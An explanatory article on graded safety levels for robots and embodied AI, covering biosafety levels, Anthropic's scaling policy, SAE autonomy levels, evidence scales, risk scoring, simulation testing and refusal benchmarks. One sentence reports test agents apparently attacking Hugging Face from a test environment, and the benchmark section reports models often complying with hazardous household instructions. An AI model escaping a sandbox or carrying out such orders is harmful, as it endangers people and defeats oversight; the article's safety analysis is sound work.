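# Graded safety levels for robots and other embodied AI systems

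## What are graded safety levels for robots, and where did the idea come from?

Graded safety levels match the precautions around a robot to the harm it could do. A regulator, a standards body or a company sorts machines into classes, from those that can hurt nobody to those that could kill many people, and sets the minimum safeguards each class needs before work begins. Biology laboratories have used such a scheme for decades, and in 2023 an AI company adapted it for software. Robots that run on AI have only partial versions so far, in machine-safety standards, drone rules, and vehicle and weapons policy.

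People might want graded safety levels because the same mistake can do far more harm in one machine than in another. Suppose one learned model controls both a light arm that sorts socks on a table and a 7.5-tonne delivery truck, and in each its estimate of an object's position is off by 20 centimetres. The error makes the arm bump somebody's hand and the truck hit a cyclist. If the arm's moving parts weigh 3 kilograms and travel at half a metre per second, they carry about 0.4 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed). The truck at 50 kilometres per hour carries about 720,000 joules, nearly two million times as much.

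A single rulebook would serve one of these machines badly, and probably both. Rules strict enough for the truck, with outside inspectors and a supervisor on call, would make the sock-sorting arm far too expensive and end cheap experiments. Rules written for the arm would rely on keeping it slow and weak, but even at the arm's speed of half a metre per second, the truck can crush a person against a wall. A compromise would burden the arm and leave the truck dangerous. There is also no agreed alternative. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, few comprehensive legal or safety frameworks exist for humanoids and service robots, and there is little consensus on how much risk is acceptable in homes and public places.

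### The basic terms

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, humanoid, vehicle or drone. The term is narrower than "robotics". In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve it for systems in which learned perception, reasoning and action form a closed loop with the surroundings. A factory arm that repeats a programmed weld is therefore a robot but not embodied AI. The researchers also note that embodied AI can be studied entirely in simulation.

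The model that drives the arm and the truck in the example would be a vision-language-action model, a learned model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions ("put the grey socks in the left bin") into robot movements. Feng and colleagues describe a robot as a stack of four layers. From bottom to top, these are the sensors and motors, the operating software, the layer that perceives and decides, and the cloud services that train and update a whole fleet. Vision-language-action models belong to the third layer. Feng and colleagues point out that the same perception model can be harmless on its own and hazardous once it is connected to motors, because physical motion can enlarge an error before anything corrects it. Filters that screen a chatbot's text for harmful content give limited protection on a robot, because an instruction with no harmful words, such as an order to hurry,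 can still produce a dangerous movement.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a heavy vehicle in motion or a joint that can pinch a finger. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, from a bruise to many deaths, whatever its probability. Probability is how likely the harm is over some stated period or number of uses. Risk combines severity and probability, and in its simplest form is their product, the expected harm:

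expected harm = probability × severity

The formula needs a common scale for different harms, which is hard to set. Suppose the arm bruises someone once in a thousand hours and the truck kills someone once in ten million (both numbers are invented). To compare the two risks, someone must first decide how many bruises equal a death, which is a moral judgement. Risk managers therefore often use a grid with severity on one side and likelihood on the other, and mark which combinations they will accept. *Risk Tiers*, a 2025 memo on advanced AI by Caputo, Campos and colleagues from the University of Oxford, gives an example in which an 85 percent chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95 percent chance of the former and a 5 percent chance of the latter might both be too high.

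### What a level consists of

A safety level pairs a class of possible harm with the safeguards required for work in that class. Caputo and colleagues call these levels risk tiers and define them as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which measures will apply. Setting the levels in advance matters because a developer who chooses safeguards only after building a machine has money and reputation at stake in the choice. Someone must instead decide how much harm is tolerable, and what happens at each threshold, before those pressures build. Written levels also let outsiders check whether the developer followed them.

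Safeguards can serve two purposes in such a scheme. Some are required of every system in a class. Others change a system enough to move it into a lower class. A weaker motor, for instance, might turn an arm that could break a wrist into one that can only bruise it. Caputo and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy a system if no available measure brings its risk down to an acceptable level. They also want developers to repeat the classification throughout a system's life. The case for repeating it is at least as strong for robots, since a new gripper or a heavier load can suddenly change the worst outcome.

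### From laboratories to AI models

The best-known scheme of this kind governs work with infectious microbes. The U.S. reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. The manual first appeared in 1984, and its fourth edition traces the four-part format to an earlier booklet that sorted disease agents into Classes 1 to 4 by hazard.

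The four biosafety levels, as ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a US government guide, describes them, run as follows:

| Level | What the laboratory handles | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard good practice, surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents, harmful if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | Self-closing, lockable doors; eyewash stations; equipment to decontaminate waste |
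| BSL-3 | Agents that may spread through the air and kill | All experiments inside safety cabinets or sealed enclosures; air that flows into the laboratory from outside it |
| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or therapy | Every BSL-3 feature, plus an isolated zone and either fully enclosed cabinets or air-supplied suits |

Two features of this system matter for robots: each level builds on the one below, and a level is assigned to the work rather than to the organism. People outside the field often get the second point wrong. According to the trade publication Lab Manager, a laboratory may handle the same organism at different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. The sock arm and the truck are a close parallel, because the same learned model does two quite different jobs. The manual is also less rigid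 than its numbered levels suggest. CDC calls it advisory, not a regulation, and bases it on a risk assessment of each protocol because, it says, no single document could list every combination of risk and remedy.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, borrowed the format for the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, grade models by their potential for catastrophe, which the policy describes as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-1 covers models that plainly pose no such risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous capability but aren't reliable enough to add much to what a search engine offers. An ASL-3 model either substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows a low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3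 model, it would have security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Before release, experts would have to try to elicit catastrophic behaviour from the model.

As in biosafety, each level added measures to those of the level below. Anthropic pledged to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It admitted that the analogy was weak in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to specify it before training an ASL-3 model.

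In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) classed the ASLs as a type of safety integrity level, which engineers in industry use to grade how rarely an electronic safeguard may fail dangerously. The resemblance is loose, since an ASL starts from how dangerous the model is, while an integrity level describes how dependable the protection is.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included an unconditional commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to delay only in limited cases, chiefly when it has a significant lead or when all its close competitors can show strong safety measures. It also requires a strong argument that the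 risk is contained, instead of defining future levels by lists of required controls, so "ASL" now refers only to the protections on existing models.

Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that it could not tell whether its models, which had come close to some thresholds, had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that the highest levels might require more than one company can do alone, and governments had been slow to act.

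Graded safety levels for robots would face both difficulties, though the first should be milder. An engineer can measure a truck's weight and speed and roughly bound the harm a collision would do, whereas there is no comparable way to measure how useful a language model would be to a weapons maker. But the risk is ambiguous again for a general-purpose robot that takes on new tasks by spoken instruction, because each new task can bring a new worst case.

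### An illustrative ladder

Anthropic's levels could not separate the sock arm from the truck, because both run the same model and both fall far below a threshold of thousands of deaths. A scheme for embodied AI has to grade the machine and its task along with the software, and start with much smaller harms. The ladder below is an example of such a scheme, though no authority has adopted it. Its rungs are called "steps" to distinguish them from published "levels".

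| Step | Worst harm possible | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | None, because the system runs only in simulation | Nothing: free experiment |
| Step 1 | Minor injury | Speed and force limits |
| Step 2 | Serious injury to one person | Remote supervision and redundant sensing |
| Step 3 | Death | Outside certification and independent audit |
| Step 4 | Many deaths | A multi-party mandate |

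Each step adds to the requirements of the steps below it, so a Step 3 machine must meet all the requirements of Steps 1 and 2 and also be certified and audited. The numbers in a requirement may change at higher steps. A delivery truck has to move faster than a sock-sorting robot, for example, but it still needs a speed limit suited to its weight and route.

At Step 2, a person elsewhere watches the machine over a network and can advise it, stop it or drive it. Redundant sensing means the machine has more than one way to detect a person, so it can still do so if one lens is dirty. Step 3 adds certification and independent audits, both carried out by outsiders. Certification is a formal finding, before sale or use, that the product meets stated requirements. An independent audit examines the developer's or operator's safety practice and records, and can continue for as long as the machine operates.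 The multi-party mandate at Step 4 is permission to act that is valid only when several independent parties grant it, for a stated purpose and time.

The ladder grades only the severity of harm, though a level could also measure other things, such as its probability. Severity is the more practical measure because nobody has a long accident record for a new learned model in a new machine. Any figure for its probability of failure would be partly a guess, while the harm from a falling arm or a moving truck is easier to estimate. Caputo and colleagues recommend something similar where numbers are unavailable. They would describe a set of representative harmful scenarios, reserve the top tier for those that happen in full, and use the lower tiers for partial versions. The drawback of a severity ladder is that a machine that might kill once in a century gets the same level as one that might kill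 every month, at least until the safeguards are examined.

"Possible" also needs a boundary, so whoever applies the ladder has to say which accidents count as realistic for the grade to be meaningful. The sock arm is at Step 1 if it is too weak to do worse than bruise someone. The truck is at Step 3 if the worst realistic accident is an ordinary collision that kills one person. But the same truck could kill many people in a crowded street, and if that accident counts, the truck would need a multi-party mandate to deliver parcels.

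## What should a level measure?

The illustrative ladder sorts machines by the worst harm they could do, but most published scales for robots and vehicles measure something else. Some grade independence, which is how much a machine does without a person, and others grade evidence, which is how well its makers and operators have shown that it is safe. A machine can be high on one scale and low on another, so a "Level 4" machine is not necessarily more capable, more dangerous or better tested than a "Level 2" one.

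A robot's capacity for harm, its independence, and the evidence about its safety can vary separately. A welding robot behind a factory fence has an arm heavy and fast enough to kill, but it repeats one programmed path and makes no decisions. A robot vacuum cleaner plans its own route around a home with nobody watching, but it is so light and slow that it can do little harm. A self-driving delivery truck is as heavy and independent after five years as on its first day, but by then its operator has five years of records showing how safe it has been.

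### Who is in control

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the best-known scale of independence. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines six levels for road vehicles based on who drives (which includes watching the road) and who takes over when the system cannot continue.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who takes over |
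|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | The person, perhaps with warnings or momentary help | The person |
| 1: Driver assistance | The person, with help in either steering or speed control | The person |
| 2: Partial | The person, who supervises while the system steers and controls speed | The person |
| 3: Conditional | The system, in set conditions | The person, when the system asks |
| 4: High | The system, in set conditions | The system |
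| 5: Full | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

A level describes the job that the design gives each party, regardless of how well they do it. SAE explains that a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in town.

The SAE levels do not measure safety. SAE leaves automatic emergency braking out of the scale because it acts only for a moment, so a car that brakes well for pedestrians but has no other automation is at Level 0. SAE (2021) also states that J3016 imposes no requirements on driving systems. According to *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), a post on an autonomous-vehicle safety blog, a vehicle that does only the minimum to qualify for Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe.

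Robohub, a robotics news site, reports that SAE added a note to its second edition warning readers not to treat the level numbers as a ranking. The first of these vehicles in commercial use was a slow shuttle without passenger controls, which would count as Level 4. It was more independent than an ordinary truck with a driver but could do far less damage.

The delivery truck would hit a cyclist just as hard at Level 4 as at Level 2. The difference is that safety at Level 2 depends partly on an attentive driver, while at Level 4 the truck must bring itself to a safe stop. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that wants to extend the SAE levels to robots and machinery, similarly argues that more automation calls for more validation, more documentation, a better fallback and closer monitoring after release. A surgical robot that positions an instrument for a surgeon needs different tests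 from one that starts to cut by itself, but that doesn't establish which robot could do the patient more harm.

### How strong is the evidence

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) proposes the most detailed scale of evidence for embodied AI. The paper is a survey by researchers from Xspark AI's SparkLab and several universities in mainland China and Hong Kong. Its scale has six levels, T0 to T5, and each describes how strong a claim of trustworthiness the evidence can support. A robot is trustworthy in this sense if it completes its intended tasks reliably while the risk stays within acceptable bounds.

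An assessor would look at five dimensions:

- **Capability adequacy:** whether the robot does the job well enough, including under varied conditions.
- **Safety and residual risk:** whether the remaining danger is acceptable, counting the times when the robot finished a task by unsafe means.
- **System assurance:** whether the sensors, computers, controls and hardware protection work dependably and contain faults.
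- **Evidence sufficiency:** whether proofs, statistics, tests and field records cover this robot, this task and this setting.
- **Deployment governance:** whether someone monitors the robot, can intervene, responds to incidents and checks changes before they go live.

The levels are cumulative:

| Level | What the evidence supports | What happens when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| T0: None | No claim yet, however impressive the demonstration | Nobody has shown what would happen |
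| T1: Constrained | Narrow, largely preset behaviour within independent limits on position, speed, force, energy and workspace | A person who supervises continuously deals with it |
| T2: Partial | Selected skills, alone or in combination, with monitoring and explicit limits on the robot's authority | The robot stops or enters a controlled state, and a person must still step in promptly |
| T3: Conditional | A complete task, from perceiving the scene to checking the result, in validated conditions | The robot recovers from specified problems, or slows down or asks for help while it is still safe to do so |
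| T4: High | Several tasks or combinations of skills within a validated operating domain | The robot handles a defined set of foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5: Sustained | A claim that stays justified as tasks, models, equipment and conditions change | Its operators check whether the evidence still holds, and keep, restrict or withdraw what the robot may do |

An operating domain is the set of tasks, places and conditions for which someone has shown the machine to be safe. The researchers' example of T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places known classes of object, within tested weights and workspaces. If its owner fits a new tool or uses it around the public, the T3 claim does not cover the new use. At T4, the robot must still protect people when it loses its planner, its learned model or its network connection. T5 means that somebody keeps checking whether the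 old evidence still applies, not that the robot is safe everywhere.

T0 covers much of what people see in promotional videos. A demonstration may leave out failed attempts, resets between takes or the person steering the robot by remote control. The researchers want developers to disclose such help, and warn that a lack of visible harm is not evidence of safety.

A robot's level cannot exceed that of its least well supported safety-critical dimension. Suppose the delivery truck drives well, has dependable brakes and has passed thorough tests, but its operator installs software updates without checking them. This weak governance limits the truck's level. The researchers would also allow a downgrade when evidence expires, monitoring becomes unavailable, an incident remains unresolved, or the robot's configuration or operating domain changes.

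No one can yet look up a robot's T-level. The researchers call the hierarchy analytical and say it is not a certification scheme, a universal risk scale or a taxonomy of autonomy. Before anyone could use it for approval, standards for each field would have to set numerical thresholds, the acceptable remaining risk, and requirements for evidence and independent assessment.

Because the T-levels grade evidence, a less capable robot can rank above a more capable one. A narrow industrial robot may reach T4 if its makers have tested it exhaustively within a tight operating domain. A general-purpose robot with a far more capable model may stay at T1 if its monitoring, fallback or change control is poor. The levels don't measure how much harm a robot could do, so the sock-sorting arm and the truck could both be at T4.

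The scale measures independence as well as evidence, since the robot relies less and less on a person from T1 to T4. A remotely driven crane with an excellent record and thorough tests could not reach T4 if its operator had to deal with every failure. The paper's example of T1 is a guarded industrial sequence in a restricted workspace, which describes the welding robot well. Years of good results would not be enough to get that robot to T4, because it would also have to do several tasks and handle foreseeable failures by itself. A regulator who wanted to reward evidence alone would have to separate it from independence.

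The *Physical AI Safety Maturity Model (PAS-MM)* (2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, grades organisations instead of machines. Its five levels are Ad-hoc, Documented, Compliant, Certified and Defense-in-depth. An organisation answers 30 questions on topics such as hazard analysis, hardware and incident response, and its score out of 90 determines its level. The researcher applied the model to about 30 organisations and found most at the lowest two levels and none at the top. This is weak evidence about the industry, because the researcher used only public information and companies may keep their safety work private. Because the level applies to the whole organisation, a company's truck and its sock-sorting arm would also receive the same level.

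### Averages and worst scores

A regulator who wants to measure several things has to decide how to combine them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) offers a useful test. Its method is meant for AI agents that organisations build for themselves. Most of the agents it covers are software, but one of its seven types is the physical agent, which includes autonomous vehicles, surgical robots and industrial automation.

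ARC scores each agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions. In the illustrative scores for a typical physical agent, four dimensions get a 3:

- autonomy, because the agent may run with no real-time oversight
- action authority, because it can carry out actions in full
- blast radius, because it works among the public
- reversibility, because nobody can undo some of its actions

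Three more dimensions score 2: how far one action leads to another, how much the agent remembers, and how sensitive its data is. The other five, which include its reach into other computer systems and the ways data could leak out, score 1. The average is therefore

(4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 5 × 1) ÷ 12 = 23 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.92

That is slightly below the middle of the scale, but Liu and colleagues put physical agents in Tier 3, the high-risk tier, because a single 3 on any dimension is enough for Tier 3, whatever the average. A system also falls into Tier 3 if it has the highest of their five autonomy levels, at which the user can only watch. They assume that level for the riskiest physical agents. Tier 3 controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may include approval by the organisation's board.

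Apart from the check on autonomy level, an agent's tier under Liu and colleagues' published rules depends only on its worst score. They say that the average helps to separate low risk from medium, but it never does under these rules. An agent is low-risk only if every dimension scores 1. An average of 1.5 or more makes an agent at least medium-risk, but reaching 1.5 requires a 2 or a 3 on some dimension, which already rules out the low tier.

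The third column below uses the same scores to show what would happen if the average decided the tier. It rounds each average to the nearest tier, using ARC's boundary of 1.5 between low and medium and an assumed boundary of 2.5 between medium and high.

| Type of agent | Average score | Tier by average | Tier in ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous software agent | 2.33 | Medium | High |
| Tool-using software agent | 2.08 | Medium | High |
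| Physical agent | 1.92 | Medium | High |
| Decision support system | 1.42 | Low | High |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | Low | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | Low | Medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete) | 1.17 | Low | Medium |

Averaging the scores rates no agent as high-risk and ranks a robot that could kill someone below a program that queries outside databases. The robot scores high on irreversible action, but its low scores on data leaks and computer access lower its average. In the extreme case, a machine with one 3 and eleven 1s would average 1.17 (14 ÷ 12), the same as a chatbot that answers questions about company documents.

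The worst-score rule avoids this error but causes others. It leaves no agent in the low tier, so none can be singled out for lighter treatment. It also puts decision support systems in the same tier as physical agents because some of them handle regulated data. The worst misclassification would be the robot vacuum, which would land in Tier 3 beside the self-driving truck because it works without real-time oversight and so scores 3 for autonomy. The more dimensions a scheme has, the more often a single high score puts an agent in the top tier. If each of twelve dimensions had an independent 20 percent chance of scoring 3 (an invented figure), 93 percent of agents would be high-risk.

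Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too strict. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build guardrails. Their argument is convincing for a property that can cause serious harm by itself, such as enough force to break a neck, but much less so for independence, which is dangerous only in a machine that can hurt somebody.

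A worst-score rule can also miss danger if the dimensions are wrong. ARC's blast radius dimension measures how widely harm could spread, from a single user to the public. A care robot that could crush the one patient it lifts would score 1 on this dimension. None of ARC's dimensions measures injury directly, though the robot should still score 3 on reversibility.

How to combine scores depends on how the things scored relate to one another. The worst hazard should set the grade if any one of several could kill. When several safeguards are all necessary, the weakest should limit the grade, which is why the weakest-dimension rule suits the T-levels. An average makes sense only where a good score on one dimension makes up for a bad score on another, and good data security does not make up for a high risk of running someone over.

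### Classifying before regulating

A study group at IEEE, the engineering association, reached a similar conclusion about single scales in a different way. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that more than 60 people took part, met for over a year and argued especially hard about how to classify humanoids. The group wanted the classification settled before anyone writes the safety standards.

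Prather and Keller (2025) give the group's reasons in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*. Most existing robot standards assume that a robot is either fixed in place or stable when switched off. A two-legged robot is neither, and it can fall on somebody when it loses power. Without agreed classes, regulators, makers and buyers can't tell which standards apply to it, and separate standards bodies may write conflicting rules. The problem is new because strong, fast robots have usually worked in cages or among trained staff, while robots in shared spaces have been small or purely animatronic. The average humanoid in the group's data weighs 66 kilograms, and future models could be as strong as industrial robots while working around untrained people.

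The group could not find a useful definition of "humanoid". If a definition requires two legs or a head, it leaves out machines with the same hazards, and if any human-like feature is enough, it takes in almost everything. The group therefore recommends a classification for all robots, based on what they can do, how they behave and where people will use them. It warns that a single scale from Class 1 to Class 5 would be simple but of limited use. Instead, it gives each feature its own example scale:

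- **Mobility** runs from 0 for a robot fixed in place to 4 for one that can climb and hold on.
- **Interaction** runs from 0 for a fully separated robot to 4 for one that deals with vulnerable people, such as children and patients.
- **Response to an emergency stop or power loss** runs from 0 for a robot that simply cuts its power to 4 for one that always moves so that a failure will not endanger anyone nearby.

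A higher mobility score tends to mean more hazards, while a higher score for response to failure means fewer. A climbing robot that simply cuts its power would score 4 + 0, and a fixed arm that always fails safely would score 0 + 4. Both total 4, but only the climbing robot could fall on someone.

The group is right that a profile describes a robot better than one number does, but a regulator still has to turn the profile into requirements. In an example from Prather and Keller, a humanoid for public use would need higher stability thresholds and a stricter response to falls than one in a closed factory, because different people could get hurt. Full classification may also come late. According to Oitzman, group leader Aaron Prather expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months from September 2025, which means between March 2027 and September 2028. A speed limit for a heavy arm need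 not wait, because it doesn't depend on whether the arm belongs to a humanoid.

### Which measure should set the requirements

A measure used to set safety requirements must be known before those requirements are met. Severity is suitable because an engineer can estimate it before the machine is built. A T-level depends on which safeguards and tests the makers have already completed, so using it to decide which tests to require would be circular.

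Severity should set the requirements, as it does on the illustrative ladder and, broadly, in drone rules. Independence is also known early, because designers choose it, but requirements based on independence alone would mean inspecting robot vacuums and not welding robots, which can do more harm.

The grader has to decide which safeguards to count when estimating the worst harm a robot could do. A good rule is to count only changes that make serious harm physically impossible, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone. Fences, sensors and software limits can fail, so they should help a machine meet the requirements of its level without moving it to a lower one. If the welding robot's fence counted, the robot would look harmless and drop to a low level, where nobody has to check the fence.

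Independence then determines who or what must provide each safeguard. The delivery truck is at Step 3 with or without a driver in the cab. If there is a driver, an assessor should check whether people stay alert on a long route, and if there isn't, whether the truck can stop safely by itself. Independence can also raise the severity grade. A kitchen robot that only loads a dishwasher can cause fairly few kinds of accidents, but one that also chooses its own chores may heat a pan of oil, which could start a fire.

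Evidence determines whether a machine may work at its step today. Engineers already grade part of this evidence, the reliability of safeguards, with performance levels and safety integrity levels. If the truck's tests no longer cover its current software, the truck stays at Step 3 because it can do as much damage as before, but it should lose its permission to drive until someone repeats the tests.

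## What can simulation and testing show before a robot works among people?

A developer can collect the first evidence about a robot without building it, by running its learned model in a simulator. The simulator calculates how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move and what the robot's sensors would register. The model receives simulated camera images and sends back movement commands, as it would in a real robot.

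Step 0 of the illustrative ladder permits almost any work that stays inside such a program. The developer of the delivery truck may let a half-trained model drive into a virtual crowd ten thousand times, and change its software between runs, without anyone's approval. The same experiment on a real street would belong at Step 4.

Simulation is a natural first step because failures injure nobody and use little more than computer time. It also lets developers test dangers that are rare or would be unethical to stage in real life, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. A real truck might drive for years before encountering this. In a simulator, developers can repeat the scene with the van a metre further back, or with rain, until they find the conditions in which the truck fails to respond safely.

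To count as "simulation only", a system must be unable to reach real machines or networks, and a test environment does not guarantee this. For example, OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that agents it was testing had probably carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Where simulators go wrong

Simulators handle free movement well and contact much less well. Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts a 400-gram mug. Friction at the two fingers has to carry the mug's weight, so each finger must press with at least

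grip force = mass × gravity ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger needs to press with only 3.9 newtons to hold the mug. If the real mug is wet and the coefficient is 0.3, each finger needs 6.5 newtons. A model that has learned to grip with 5 newtons will hold the mug in every simulated run but drop the wet one every time. Extra simulated runs won't reveal the problem, because every run contains the same error. Developers can vary the friction from run to run, but they still have to guess the range.

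Sensors are also hard to simulate accurately. Glare, steam and smeared lenses affect real cameras, but a simulator reproduces only the faults that somebody programmed into it or that appeared in its training data.

People are harder to simulate than objects. A simulated person follows a script or a statistical model, while a real one may reach past the robot's arm for a dropped sock, or stand a little closer each week because nothing has gone wrong. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that direct humanoids working alongside people. It used scripted human behaviour so that others could repeat the sessions, but acknowledges that a script misses much of the variety in how people behave around robots.

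Researchers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by running the same policies (the learned programs that choose a robot's movements) in both. *RoboWorld* (2026) did this with eight policies. Its simulator is a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The researchers took tasks and starting images from RoboArena, a ranking based on trials with real robots. They let each policy act inside the simulator and had the language model GPT-4o score the results. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989, where 1 would mean that they lie exactly on a rising straight line, and the two rankings were nearly identical. The whole evaluation took 100 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip.

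Other simulators do almost as well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, measured against 752 real picking tasks. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because they were compared with fewer real attempts. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

Figures like these justify using simulation to choose between policies, but they are much weaker evidence of safety, because two sets of scores can be correlated without being equal. Suppose three policies succeed in 60, 70 and 80 percent of real attempts, and in 80, 90 and 100 percent of simulated ones. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, but the best policy never fails in simulation and fails one in five real attempts. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that correlation is unstable when policies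 have similar real success rates. It therefore also checks whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly, with a larger penalty for ranking a much worse policy above a good one.

A developer can't correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed margin either, because simulators can overestimate or underestimate real performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared four policies on four tasks, including grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile, from 20 starting arrangements per task. Scores were slightly higher in the simulator than in reality. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot placing a bowl and a spoon had a success rate of 80 percent in simulation and 100 percent in reality. The correlation between simulated and real results in that study was 0.96 for success at general manipulation, but 0.84 for the total score.

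The *X2Real* robot also completed the bowl-and-spoon task differently in the two settings, which a success rate doesn't show. An arm that sets the spoon down smoothly and one that first sweeps across the table would both count as successful, though only the second might hit somebody's hand. A simulator can therefore predict success well but still give the wrong force for a strike, because that force depends on contact.

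Developers can get more from an imperfect simulator by pairing it with a smaller number of real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a design in which researchers test a random sample of objects both in simulation and in reality, and the remaining objects only in simulation. The paired trials show how far the simulated results tend to be from the real ones. They also expose a less obvious source of mismatch, the random numbers many policies use to choose their movements, which may make the same policy act differently from the same starting point.

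### How much a clean record proves

A robot that has never failed dangerously in testing may still do so later. How reassuring its record is depends on the number of trials. Let p be the chance of a dangerous failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

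(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 20 test runs without a failure, a robot's true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, and after 300 it could be as high as about 1 percent. If the true rate were above the limit for that number of runs, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

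The same reasoning applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant average rate. If a robot runs for T hours without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is about 340 years of continuous work for one robot, or about four months for a fleet of 1,000. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

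Few developers could run 1,000 robots for four months without putting them to work, so this kind of evidence mostly comes after the deployment decision it should inform. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A thousand runs on one dry table with the same dozen socks are weak evidence of how a robot will behave in a damp laundry room. Results collected before a software update may not apply to the updated robot.

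Staging dangerous situations reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose a child runs in front of the truck once every 1,000 hours (an invented figure). To keep these collisions below one per million hours, the truck must hit the child in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. Showing that takes about 3,000 encounters without a collision, which a simulator can easily supply, instead of three million hours of ordinary operation.

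The calculation is reliable only if the figure of once every 1,000 hours comes from real streets and the simulator's brakes, road surface and child behave like real ones. Otherwise, more runs will make the result more precise without correcting the error. The calculation also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to simulate.

### Do the models recognise danger?

Researchers also test the model's judgement separately from the machine. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The simplest ones measure whether a model refuses a plainly harmful order.

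*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in a simulated home with 45 scenes, including kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms. Each model received 1,350 hazardous instructions, divided equally among harm to people, damage to the surroundings and damage to the robot. The table shows how often each model refused to make a plan.

| Model | Harm to people | Damage to surroundings | Damage to the robot |
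|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 90% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 12% | 22% |
| Grok-2 Vision | 60% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 46% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 2% | 4% |

The middle column is more worrying than its heading suggests. One of its instructions, to set fire to the curtains, could kill everyone in the home. The models refused much more often when the instruction named a human victim than when they had to work out that somebody might get hurt.

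GLM-4V-9B has the best refusal rates in the table, but it successfully carried out fewer than 5 percent of harmless instructions in the simulator, while the other four models managed 64 to 70 percent. It failed to turn most of its plans into working actions, even though it didn't refuse the harmless instructions. A low rate of completed harm can therefore reflect incompetence, and a more capable successor with the same judgement would be more dangerous.

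All five models are now old. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four unsafe instructions to six newer models. Four of them (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. The test was small, and a model that refuses in most trials may still comply in others. Refusals of plain instructions are also weak evidence that a model would resist deliberate misuse, since a person who wants a robot to do harm will look for ways around them.

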